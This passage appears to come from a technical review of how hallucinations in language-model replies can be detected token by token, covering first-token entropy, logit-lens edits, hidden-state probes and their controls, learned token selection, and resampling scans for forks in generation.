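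Many of the reported failures have this form. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77% to 83% of the failures with a correct first token also had a second token that continued a correct alias. The average entropy at that second token was only 0.05 to 0.10. Yeom and colleagues infer that the model had committed to a whole wrong phrase by the first token. Their example is the reply "George Washington Carver" where the correct answer is George Washington. But that reply contains "George Washington", so ordinary alias matching would have marked it correct. Low entropy at the second token may also mean only that the model was finishing a word, as "hagen" finishes "Copen".

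The choice of step is also uncertain. The two smallest Qwen models often started their short replies with "The", which can begin an answer such as "The Beatles" or a sentence such as "The capital is", where the answer comes later. If the alias list includes a name that starts with "The", the word's probability counts toward the correct answer, whatever the model writes next.

### The first token of a wrong span

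Many wrong answers in the Yeom study only become wrong at a later token. A token's position within a wrong name or phrase therefore matters for detection, and *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* measures how much. It uses RAGTruth, a dataset of replies based on supplied documents or data, in which human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicts or doesn't support. An unsupported statement can be true, so a hallucination in this dataset is not always a factual error.

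The study covers Mistral-7b-Instruct and the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models, with 1,395 to 1,953 marked spans per model. It recomputed the output scores for every token, then grouped the tokens in marked spans by position. It compared each group with all unmarked tokens, using entropy, the probability of the chosen token and several other measures.

Entropy was the best measure for separating first tokens from unmarked text. The drop in AUROC from near 0.8 at the first token to barely above chance afterwards appeared in all four models, in both the first marked span of a reply and later ones. The AUROC for first tokens varied widely when computed within individual replies, so a threshold that works on average may fail on a particular reply.

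Entropy drops after the first token of a name because the model conditions each token on the ones before it. After "the Sydney Opera House was designed by", a model may give similar probabilities to "Jørn" and "Frank", but once it has written "Frank", "Gehry" may be almost certain. Entropy is therefore low at the second token even though that token is part of the error. A detector that averages entropy over the whole name would dilute the one informative value, the entropy at the first token.

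A correct name also tends to have high entropy at its first token and low entropy afterwards. The study compares wrong first tokens with all unmarked tokens, most of which are likely to be function words or the ends of words. Part of the 0.8 could therefore reflect the difference between starting a name and continuing a sentence. The study checks whether position alone explains the pattern, but it groups the unmarked tokens by their place in the reply, not in a name. Comparing the first tokens of wrong names with those of correct names would show how much of the signal comes from errors.

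### Confidence at the first answer token

Gabriel and Wang come closer to that comparison, because they look only at the first token of short answers, right or wrong. They find it by skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They then take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and convert the entropy $H$ into a confidence score:

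$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. An even split between two tokens scores 0.85, whether they are "Saint" and "St" or "Copenhagen" and "Aarhus", so spelling variants lower this score just as they raise plain entropy.

Gabriel and Wang tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and works. They compared first-token confidence with a method that needs more computation: it samples ten further answers, groups them by meaning and measures how many agree with the greedy answer. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, and the sampling method had 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so they describe the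 two methods as roughly matched. Asking the model to state its own confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.700.

| Measure | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning across samples | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 |

The two leading methods largely measure the same uncertainty. Combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average over first-token confidence alone. First-token confidence, which takes less compute, may also benefit from finer measurement. When Gabriel and Wang checked only whether the ten samples started with the same word as the greedy answer, the average AUROC was 0.752. This check can produce only eleven different scores, whereas entropy is calculated from the exact probabilities.

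None of this shows that the first token decides the answer. Gabriel and Wang didn't measure entropy at later positions, so they can't say whether the first position is the best one to use. They also compute the score before the model has written any of the answer, so it could mainly reflect how difficult the question is. Predictions from hidden states before generation have the same problem. A model that gives nearly all the probability to a wrong first token still gets a high score, so they recommend the method only as a first check that takes little compute.

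### Correct tokens that lose at the output

An output probability doesn't show whether the correct token had more support earlier in the network. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tests this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden states of middle layers. This gives every token a score at each of those layers, as if the network ended there.

The study used 500 PopQA questions and eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It put three solved examples before each question so that replies would start with the answer, and at least 96% of the correct replies did. It counted a question as a failure if the first token of the listed answer (the correct token) wasn't the top-scoring token at the output, ignoring punctuation and special tokens. It then compared the correct token with up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of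 question, such as other places for a birthplace question. The correct token counted as readable if its best score in the middle layers beat the best score of every decoy.

By this test, the correct token was readable in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model. Random scores would place it above all eight decoys one time in nine, or 11%. Two other ways of reading the hidden states gave 27% to 43%, and a control trained on shuffled labels gave 10% to 15%. The three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so whether a particular answer counts as readable depends heavily on the method.

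A readable answer also need not have the highest score in the whole vocabulary, because the decoys may not include the wrong answer that the model goes on to give. If a model writes "Aarhus" for Utzon's birthplace, "Copen" could outscore eight decoy places in the middle layers and still score below "Aarhus" in every one of those layers.

To see what the correct token lacked at the output, the study looks at logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. A token's logit depends on how far the final hidden state points in that token's direction in the output layer. With $h$ as the final hidden state and $u_a$ as the direction of the correct token (a vector of length 1), the study makes the edit

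$$h' = h + (T - h \cdot u_a)\, u_a$$

The edit sets the support for the correct token to $T$, the median level in questions that the same model answers correctly. This made the correct first token the most likely in 83% to 92% of failures. A change of the same size in a random direction did so in less than 1%, and setting the wrong token's support to its typical level in correct replies did so in 3% to 8%. The wrong token can stay ahead after the edit because raising the correct token's logit can also raise the wrong token's. In five newer Qwen3 base models, the success rate ranged from 47% at 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 14 billion.

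The edit requires the correct answer and would raise that token's logit whether or not the model had any trace of the fact, so its success isn't evidence that the model almost answered correctly. The study also paired readable and unreadable failures that had similar gaps between the correct and wrong logits. The edit recovered fewer of the readable ones in all five Qwen3 models, by 8 to 31 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only three.

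Rewording prompts gives better evidence that a model can have a fact available but not use it. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one prompt format produced the right answer and another did not. The study copied the hidden state at the last position, about three quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful run into the failing one. This restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. The failing run therefore lacked support for the correct answer that the model could produce when the same question was in another format.

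These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original code normalised the final hidden state twice, and the top token in its reconstructed scores matched the model's actual top token only 16% to 88% of the time. With the corrected code, they match 96% to 100% of the time. The error had made it appear that some models respond to the edit and others don't, a claim the revised paper withdraws. Comparing reconstructed scores with the model's real output on a few dozen prompts is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

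*On the Tip of the Tongue* also let the models continue writing after the edit at the first token. Between 83% and 93% of the failures then started with the correct token, but only 31% to 38% ended in a correct answer. Some of the recovered tokens, such as "Adam", also start another answer to the same kind of question, and the model may have completed that one instead.

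## Reading correctness from hidden states, position by position

A wrong token with a probability of 0.99 looks the same at the output as a right token with a probability of 0.99. The hidden state that produces the probability is a vector of several thousand numbers, so it could still differ between the two cases. Researchers can check this with a probe, and they can compare probes at different positions to see where in a reply correctness is easiest to read.

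### Training a probe

The researcher gives a model a few thousand questions, stores its hidden states as it answers and grades the answers. Each answer then supplies one training example, which consists of the vector $h_{l,t}$ at a chosen layer $l$ and position $t$, and a label $z$ that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

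$$\hat p(z=1 \mid h_{l,t}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_{l,t}+b)}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. It doesn't change the language model. The researcher then runs the probe on new questions and calculates its AUROC.

For the opera house question, the position could be the last token of the question, the word "in", or the last token of "Copenhagen". It has to be the same kind of position in every reply, so a probe at the answer tokens depends on how well the researcher extracted the short answers. Orgad and colleagues choose the layer by trying all of them at each position and keeping the one that scores best on a separate validation set.

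Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a simpler probe. They average the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for those it answered wrongly ($\mu_{\text{false}}$), and measure how far a new hidden state lies along the line from one average to the other:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{\text{false}})$$

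This probe worked reasonably well with 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues prefer simple probes partly because a model could more plausibly use information that such a probe can read while it generates text.

### Controls

Each hidden state in Mistral-7b has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe with that many weights can almost always fit 2,000 training answers perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its score on new questions is evidence that the hidden states carry information about correctness.

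Those questions must not appear in the probe's training data. If a researcher samples four answers to each question and splits the answers at random, most questions will appear in both the training and the test data. The probe can then score well by recognising questions from its training data. Splitting by question instead prevents this. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes making this mistake in an earlier paper, where several examples came from the same source item and a random split put some in the training set and others in the test set.

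The probe also has to beat simple measurements such as length. On 170 grade-school mathematics problems, Kirin's probe had an AUROC of 0.745, while solution length and token probabilities alone gave 0.731. Combining them all gave 0.797, so the hidden states added 0.066 to what the simple measurements achieved.

Even that gain is doubtful, because many of the labels depended on length. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin could read were correct. Many of the "wrong" solutions had been cut off at the limit, so a probe could score well by predicting which solutions would be long. Prompt length can also predict correctness. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Qwen2.5-1.5B would solve mathematics problems with greedy decoding. Question length gave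 an AUROC of 0.73, and their linear probe gave 0.68.

Another control is to shuffle the labels between questions before splitting the data, keeping each question's labels together, and then retrain the probe. The AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays well above that, the probe is probably recognising questions from its training data. Repeating the shuffle also shows how far the score varies by chance. However, shuffling can't rule out that a good score on the real labels comes from length or difficulty, because it breaks their connection with the labels too.

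### Scores from the question to the end of the reply

Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten datasets. The AUROC was high immediately after the question, fell during the reply, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again near the end, though by less. The table gives their results for two of the models. Winobias tests which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The last column uses only the lowest logit among the answer tokens, without a probe.

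| Model and dataset | End of question | Last token of reply | Last answer token | Lowest answer logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
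| Llama3-8b-instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Moving the probe from the last token of the reply to the last answer token raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.18. The gain was smallest for Llama 3 on TriviaQA, where the probe's AUROC was also only 0.04 higher than that of the lowest answer logit. The hidden states therefore added little to the output scores there, but a great deal on Winobias.

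The probe did better at the answer's last token than at its first token or the token before the answer. Entropy shows the opposite pattern and is most informative at the first token of a name. This is because entropy describes a choice the model is about to make, while the hidden state at the end of "Copenhagen" already includes the whole name. At "in", where the model chooses the city, the probe has less information about the answer. The best-scoring probe is therefore checking an answer the model has already written. Luo and colleagues trace the probe's signal to two routes, one from the question and one from the answer itself.

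Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but few probes did better than using the lowest answer logit, which needs no training. The scoring also favored the probes, because if one ranked wrong answers above right ones on the new dataset, the researchers reversed its scores. An AUROC of 0.4 therefore counted as 0.6, and no result could fall below 0.5.

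The probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has separate signals of correctness rather than one universal signal. A probe trained on trivia might therefore work for the opera house question but fail on a question about pronouns.

### Letting a classifier choose the tokens

Averaging the hidden states over the whole reply would avoid having to find the answer, but it can bury the signal. Suppose that only one of $T$ tokens differs between right and wrong replies, by an amount $\delta$, and that every token has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging reduces the difference to $\delta/T$ and the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, which leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of

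$$\frac{\delta/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

In a 100-token reply, this is a tenth of the ratio at the informative token. The real loss is probably smaller, because other tokens also carry some of the signal.

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* trains one network to select tokens and judge the reply at the same time. The method, called HaMI, gives every token a hallucination score and averages the highest ones, which means the top two in a reply of 10 to 19 tokens. With $\bar s$ for this average, training minimises

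$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \bar s_{\text{wrong}} + \bar s_{\text{right}}$$

plus a penalty when neighbouring tokens have very different scores. It needs only a grade for each reply, with no marks on individual tokens. In return, it assumes that a correct reply contains no wrong tokens. A reply that credits the opera house to Frank Gehry but names Copenhagen breaks this assumption. The grader marks it correct, so training lowers the score of the false name.

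The paper compared this selection with three fixed positions, using two models and two datasets. The average AUROC was 0.866 for the selected tokens, 0.848 for the last token, 0.828 for the one before it and 0.817 for the first. The gain over the last token ranged from 0.007 to 0.030. With about 400 test questions in each comparison, the smallest gains could be due to chance. The replies averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so there were few tokens to select from. HaMI also multiplies the hidden states by a factor based on how well several sampled answers agree in meaning. This raised the average AUROC by 0.033, a larger gain than selecting tokens gave over using the last one.

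Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAFaCT*, separate the selection from the judgement. They first train a small classifier on the hidden state at the reply's last token. They then trace its output back to the individual tokens with DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's output on the real input with its output on a blank one and divides the difference among the inputs. This gives each token $i$ a vector of contributions $a_i$. The length of the vector determines the token's share of the total:

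$$C_i = \frac{e^{\lVert a_i \rVert}}{\sum_j e^{\lVert a_j \rVert}}$$

LAFaCT keeps the tokens with the largest shares, stopping when those shares add up to a set total. A second network reads the hidden states of these tokens forwards and backwards and condenses them into one vector. LAFaCT then compares this vector with the five most similar factual examples and the five most similar hallucinated ones from the training data, and chooses the class with the higher average similarity.

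Wang and colleagues tested the selection step by replacing it with other ways of choosing tokens. They used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Tokens used | TruthfulQA, Llama 2 | TruthfulQA, Llama 3 | GSM8K, Llama 2 | GSM8K, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.820 | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.843 |
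| Last token | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.821 | 0.836 |
| Chosen by entropy | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
| Chosen by importance to the meaning | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| Chosen by DeepLIFT | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.871 | 0.893 |

Selecting tokens with DeepLIFT beat using all tokens by 0.036 to 0.084 and using only the last token by 0.036 to 0.057. Selecting tokens by entropy was at most slightly better than using the last token, which fits the earlier evidence that entropy is often highest at tokens outside the answer.

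"All tokens" in this table may not mean a simple average, so a closer comparison is Mind, a detector that combines the average hidden state with the state at the last token. For Llama 2, LAFaCT's lead over Mind was 0.042 on GSM8K and 0.045 on medical questions, where the average reply was longer than 100 tokens. The lead was 0.016 on TriviaQA and 0.011 on CoQA, which have very short answers. We would expect a larger lead on longer replies from dilution, but the detectors differ in other ways too, so token selection may not account for the whole lead.

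Choosing the right reply tokens may not matter for short trivia answers. LLM Factoscope, which Wang and colleagues describe as analysing the last token of the prompt, scored 0.859 on TriviaQA with Llama 2, and LAFaCT scored 0.858. When LAFaCT was trained only on other datasets, its TriviaQA score fell to 0.712. That is lower than the 0.806 scored by SAR, which weights output probabilities by each token's relevance and needs no training.

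*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of using a reply's tokens to detect hallucinations: all tokens combined, the first token, the last token, every token judged separately, and windows of neighbouring tokens. For separate tokens and windows, the whole reply counted as a hallucination if any one of them tested positive. The accuracies below are for Llama-2-7B on news summaries and on HaluEval, a collection of factual and hallucinated responses.

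| Tokens used | News summaries | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens combined | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| First token | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Last token | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Every token separately | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Windows of two tokens | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Windows of four tokens | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Windows of eight tokens | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The near-chance results for the last token are hard to reconcile with the AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 in LAFaCT's test of another Llama 2 model at the same position. They also conflict with a result in the same paper, where hidden states alone classified HaluEval replies with an accuracy of 0.76, because the near-chance methods had access to those hidden states as well as other features. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the windows' success to their uniform size, which suggests that the other inputs may have failed for technical reasons. A few neighbouring tokens may well be more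 informative than one, but these figures don't reliably show how much more.

Labelling a reply incorrect because of one window also makes false alarms more likely for longer replies. If each of $M$ windows gives a false alarm with probability $f$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one is $1-(1-f)^M$. A correct reply of 52 tokens contains 25 windows of four tokens if a new window starts at every second token. With a false alarm rate of 1% per window, the detector would wrongly flag 22% of such replies.

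### Probes that read only the question

Orgad and colleagues' probes already scored 0.72 to 0.82 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A text-only classifier usually beat their probe on TriviaQA, but it transferred less well than the probe to other factual questions.

When both were trained on trivia and tested on people's birth years, the probe scored 0.68 to 0.83 and the text classifier 0.58 to 0.72. On Olympic gold medals, the probe scored 0.59 to 0.77 and the text classifier 0.57 to 0.64, although the text classifier did better for the Qwen model. A text classifier can learn that certain trivia topics are difficult, but that helps little with birth years. The probe seems to have picked up how familiar the model is with the subject. For the 7B Mistral model, the correct answers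 with the highest scores included those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" tended to have the lowest scores. These answers counted as wrong, so part of the AUROC comes from predicting refusals. Some wrong answers had high scores, including a birth year of 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The model's familiarity with Milne evidently wasn't enough for it to get the exact year right.

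Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on trivia, and the probes hardly worked on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics and programming problems and got better results. Their probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an average AUROC of 0.84 on mathematics with greedy decoding, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the problem. The word-based classifier was stronger on programming, where it slightly beat the probe in one of the six model settings.

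To find out what such probes detect, Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They estimated each model's success rate from repeated attempts. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' success rates. Measurement noise probably explains part of the gap for gpt-oss-20b, which made only five attempts per problem. It explains less for the two Qwen mathematics models, which made 50 attempts per problem, yet the correlation still reached only 0.64. Even so, for gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. The hidden state therefore contains some information about what is difficult for this model.

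Predictions from the question became worse when gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer. Its accuracy, taking the most common of five answers, rose from 86.6% at the low reasoning setting to 92.0% at the high one, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One possible reason is that more of the outcome depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet written. There were also fewer failures to train on. A non-linear probe still scored 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may be in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

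### Question difficulty or the fate of one answer

A probe can have a high AUROC without detecting anything about a particular answer. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time, and a probe recognises only which half a question comes from. A random correct answer comes from the easy half with probability 0.9, and a random wrong answer comes from the hard half with probability 0.9. The probe therefore ranks the pair properly 81% of the time and ties 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is

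$$0.81 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.18) = 0.90$$

This hypothetical probe could not help choose between two answers to the same question. To test whether a probe can, a researcher samples several answers to each question and compares each right answer only with wrong answers to the same question. A probe that reads only difficulty scores 0.5 on these pairs.

Probes at the end of the question must also score 0.5 on this test. The hidden state there is the same for every sampled answer, because the model computes it from the same text, and this remains true at later positions until the answers diverge. If one reply says that Utzon "was born in Copenhagen" and another is identical except for "Aarhus", their hidden states are the same up to and including "in". A probe at that point could only estimate the odds of each city, not predict which one would be sampled.

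A probe can separate answers once their texts differ. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe at the last answer token to pick the one most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three datasets they tested, which question difficulty alone can't explain. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some questions where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right. Greedy decoding does badly on those questions almost by definition, so a random pick from the 30 answers is a fairer baseline.

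Because that probe reads the finished answer, Kirin asked whether the samples could be told apart earlier. He studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token, on artificial logic problems with the answers True, False and Unknown. At first he stopped reading at the line that gives the final answer, but he found that 56% of the solutions had stated the correct conclusion before that line. He therefore switched to the first 48 tokens and kept only solutions that had not yet given an answer.

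The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 on these openings, against 0.515 for token probabilities. On another 1,164 questions, however, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. The 95% interval is about 64% to 84% if the pairs are independent, so the probe seems to detect something about the individual answer.

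It may partly be detecting timing, because the effect was strongest when the wrong solution went on to state its answer first. The same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a related model. The logic problems also don't require recalling facts, so the result may not apply to questions like the one about the opera house.

### Whether the probe reads the text or the model's knowledge

A probe that separates two attempts could be using information visible in their text. Kirin fine-tuned a language model to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens, and this model did about as well as the probe, including on pairs of answers to the same question. Much of the signal was therefore available in the text.

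Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested this objection by having a second model process a reply written by the first. A classifier uses the second model's hidden states to find the first token of each error. Such tokens are rare, so they report the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of errors that the classifier finds with the share of flagged tokens that do start an error. A random classifier's score is about equal to the share of all tokens that start an error.

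They ran SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on Mistral-7B's replies. The best classifier on SmolLM2's hidden states scored 0.242, the best one on Mistral's own scored 0.221, and random guessing scored 0.005. SmolLM2's states gave better results with three of the five classifier designs, and Mistral's did with the two simplest. They used only 57 error onsets for testing and a single training run for each design, so the results show at most that the two models' states are about equally useful.

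These replies came from RAGTruth, so a model can check them against the supplied source without having learned the facts. This makes equal performance less surprising than it would be for answers from memory. A more capable reader may also do better because it has learned more facts. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 0.471 on SmolLM2's replies to a different set of questions, while SmolLM2's own hidden states scored 0.25 to 0.38, depending on the classifier and layers.

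The objection applies most strongly at the exact answer tokens. Any model that has read "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" and then "Copenhagen" can form a hidden state that reflects whether the answer fits the question. Mistral's hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones there, but that doesn't establish that Mistral had the correct answer available when it chose the city. A better test would be to train a second probe on the hidden states of another model reading the same tokens. If the other model was at least as capable and the probe on Mistral's states still did clearly better, Mistral's states would have to contain information that a competent reader couldn't get from the text.

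### What a probe can't show about causes

The position where a probe scores highest need not be where the model determines its answer, and LAFaCT's attributions have a similar limit. In one of its examples, the tokens of a reply's false claim that writing in space is impossible get high scores. These scores measure how much the tokens affected a classifier's judgment of the finished reply, not how much they affected what the model wrote next.

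A model may also carry information that it never uses. Kirin tried to improve Ouro-RLTT's answers by pushing its hidden states in directions taken from probes, by branching from altered states and by running the layers more times on questions the probe marked as hard. None of this helped. He tested only some methods and strengths, so the failures don't prove that the model never uses the information. They do show that pushing hidden states in a direction that predicts correct answers doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate.

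Suppose a probe at "Utzon" predicts with an AUROC of 0.8 whether the reply will name the right city. Writing the architect's name may make the model more likely to give his birthplace correctly, or the model may have learned enough about Utzon to produce both facts, and would have written "Copenhagen" without naming him. The probe's score on the original replies can't distinguish these explanations. Replacing "Utzon" with "Gehry" could, because it would make "Copenhagen" less likely under the first explanation and leave it about as likely under the second.

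## Replacing a token and regenerating the rest

Resampling can test whether "Utzon" helps cause "Copenhagen". The researcher generates many continuations after each of two architects' names and compares how often the answers are correct. The text before the name is the same in both groups, so a difference beyond sampling noise must come from the name.

### One swap and its margin of error

Suppose the prefix is "It was designed by" and the researcher adds either "Jørn" or "Frank" as the next token, then samples 30 continuations of each. In this invented example, 24 of the 30 replies name the right city after "Jørn" and 6 of 30 do after "Frank". The difference is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and its standard error is

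$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{30}} \approx 0.10$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.80, so 60 replies are enough to detect an effect of this size. Halving the standard error takes four times as many replies.

The swap sets only one token. After "Frank", the model might write "Lloyd Wright" instead of "Gehry", so the second rate is an average over all the architects it could name.

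Two tokens can also lead to very different chances of a correct answer even when that chance changes little along the original reply. If the model gives "Jørn" a probability of 0.9 and "Frank" 0.1, its chance of a correct answer before this step is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. Writing "Jørn" raises the chance by 0.06, to 0.80, while writing "Frank" lowers it by 0.54, to 0.20. How important the step looks therefore depends on which token the original reply contains.

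### Scanning a whole reply

Scanning a 200-token answer with 30 continuations at each position takes 6,000 continuations. Each continuation averages about 100 tokens, so the scan generates about 600,000 tokens. Also testing one alternative token at every position doubles this to about 1.2 million.

Bigelow and colleagues introduced this kind of scan in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, at a cost of about a million tokens, or two dollars, per answer. GPT-3.5 first answered each question with greedy decoding. At each position in that answer they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations after each one. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$, the outcome distribution at position $t$ is

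$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x, y_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

To find sudden jumps in it, they then measured how far each $o_t$ lies from the distribution at the start of the reply, and fitted the resulting series with straight segments separated by breaks, known as change points. This method can miss a jump. If two answers both start at 50%, the distance from the start is the same whether the first or the second has reached 90%, so the method would miss a switch between those two states.

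The table gives the share of answers with at least one change point. Most tasks had 30 questions, so the estimates are imprecise. The share was 43% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%.

| Task | What it tests | Answers with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | tracking a coin | 0% | 0.20 |
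| LastLetter | joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | mathematics | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | academic subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | writing a story with a set ending | 7% | 0.27 |

When Bigelow and colleagues found no change point, the model had usually favoured one answer confidently throughout. This was the more common pattern on both factual tasks, which supports the view that many answers are largely settled before the model writes them.

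The last column estimates how well an answer withstands sampling. At each step, the hazard $h_t$ is the total probability of alternatives that would shift the final answers by more than a set distance. With only two possible answers, that distance means moving at least 42 percentage points from one to the other. The survival rate is then

$$S = \prod_t (1 - h_t)$$

The paper gives survival as one minus the product of the hazards, which would rise along the reply. Its curves fall, so this is probably a misprint. A hazard of 2% at each of 100 tokens lowers survival to 0.13. The calculation assumes that the model has followed the original reply up to each token, but a sampled reply soon departs from it through some harmless change of wording. Survival is therefore not the share of sampled replies that keep their answer, and CoinFlip can have a survival rate of 0.20 with no change points.

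One HotpotQA question asks about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, almost every continuation ended in Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Starting the name with "Robin" instead gave a very different set of answers. The first mention of the name was therefore the decisive step, but a grader looking for the exact answer tokens could easily pick the later mention, where the model gave the name as its answer.

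In an MMLU physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to the correct value, 8.9, but on the next line it answered 9.8. The fork came at the first digit of the answer, where the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%.

The punctuation forks come from mathematics. In one GSM8K problem, the most likely answer was \$3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and \$504 if it didn't. Both were wrong, because the correct answer was 21. A researcher interested in correctness should therefore label each answer right or wrong before looking for jumps.

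*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakens Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's preference for frequent tokens. In three GSM8K problems, the altered model's solution first differs from the original at a comma, a full stop or the word "The", and it includes a quantity that the original leaves out. The paper presents these cases as illustrations. The preference stays weakened for the rest of the solution, so the one token may not account for the whole improvement.

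### How many apparent forks are noise

A long scan produces some forks by chance. If the true rate of correct answers is 0.5 throughout, the difference between two neighbouring positions has a standard error of 0.13 with 30 continuations from each. Jumps of 0.25 or more will occur at about one position in twenty, or about ten times in a 200-token answer.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured this noise on 100 MMLU questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. They sampled 200 continuations at each position, or 1,000 for a few questions, and used 1.77 billion tokens for the main dataset. The noise fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected for independent draws. With more samples, most of the apparent jumps disappeared, leaving a few sharp breaks and long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly. When they counted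 only jumps of at least 0.15 between neighbouring positions, 35 questions remained in their analysis, and 21 remained at 0.20, which suggests that large forks occur in a minority of answers.

Because the curve is mostly smooth, neighbouring positions can share data. *Forking Fast* finds the breaks first and then averages counts within each stretch between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, averaging was as accurate as using 3.3 times as many continuations without it. Near a fork, the error rose from 0.07 with a gap of four tokens between tested positions to 0.16 with a gap of sixteen, by which point the scan had in effect missed the fork. At the largest forks, averaging was slightly less accurate than the raw counts.

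A scan that uses little compute can therefore supply candidate positions, but the largest jump measured among 200 positions will usually be partly due to chance. Drawing a fresh sample of, say, 200 continuations after each of the two competing tokens gives an unbiased estimate of the jump at that position and requires only 400 more continuations.

### Critical tokens and marked errors

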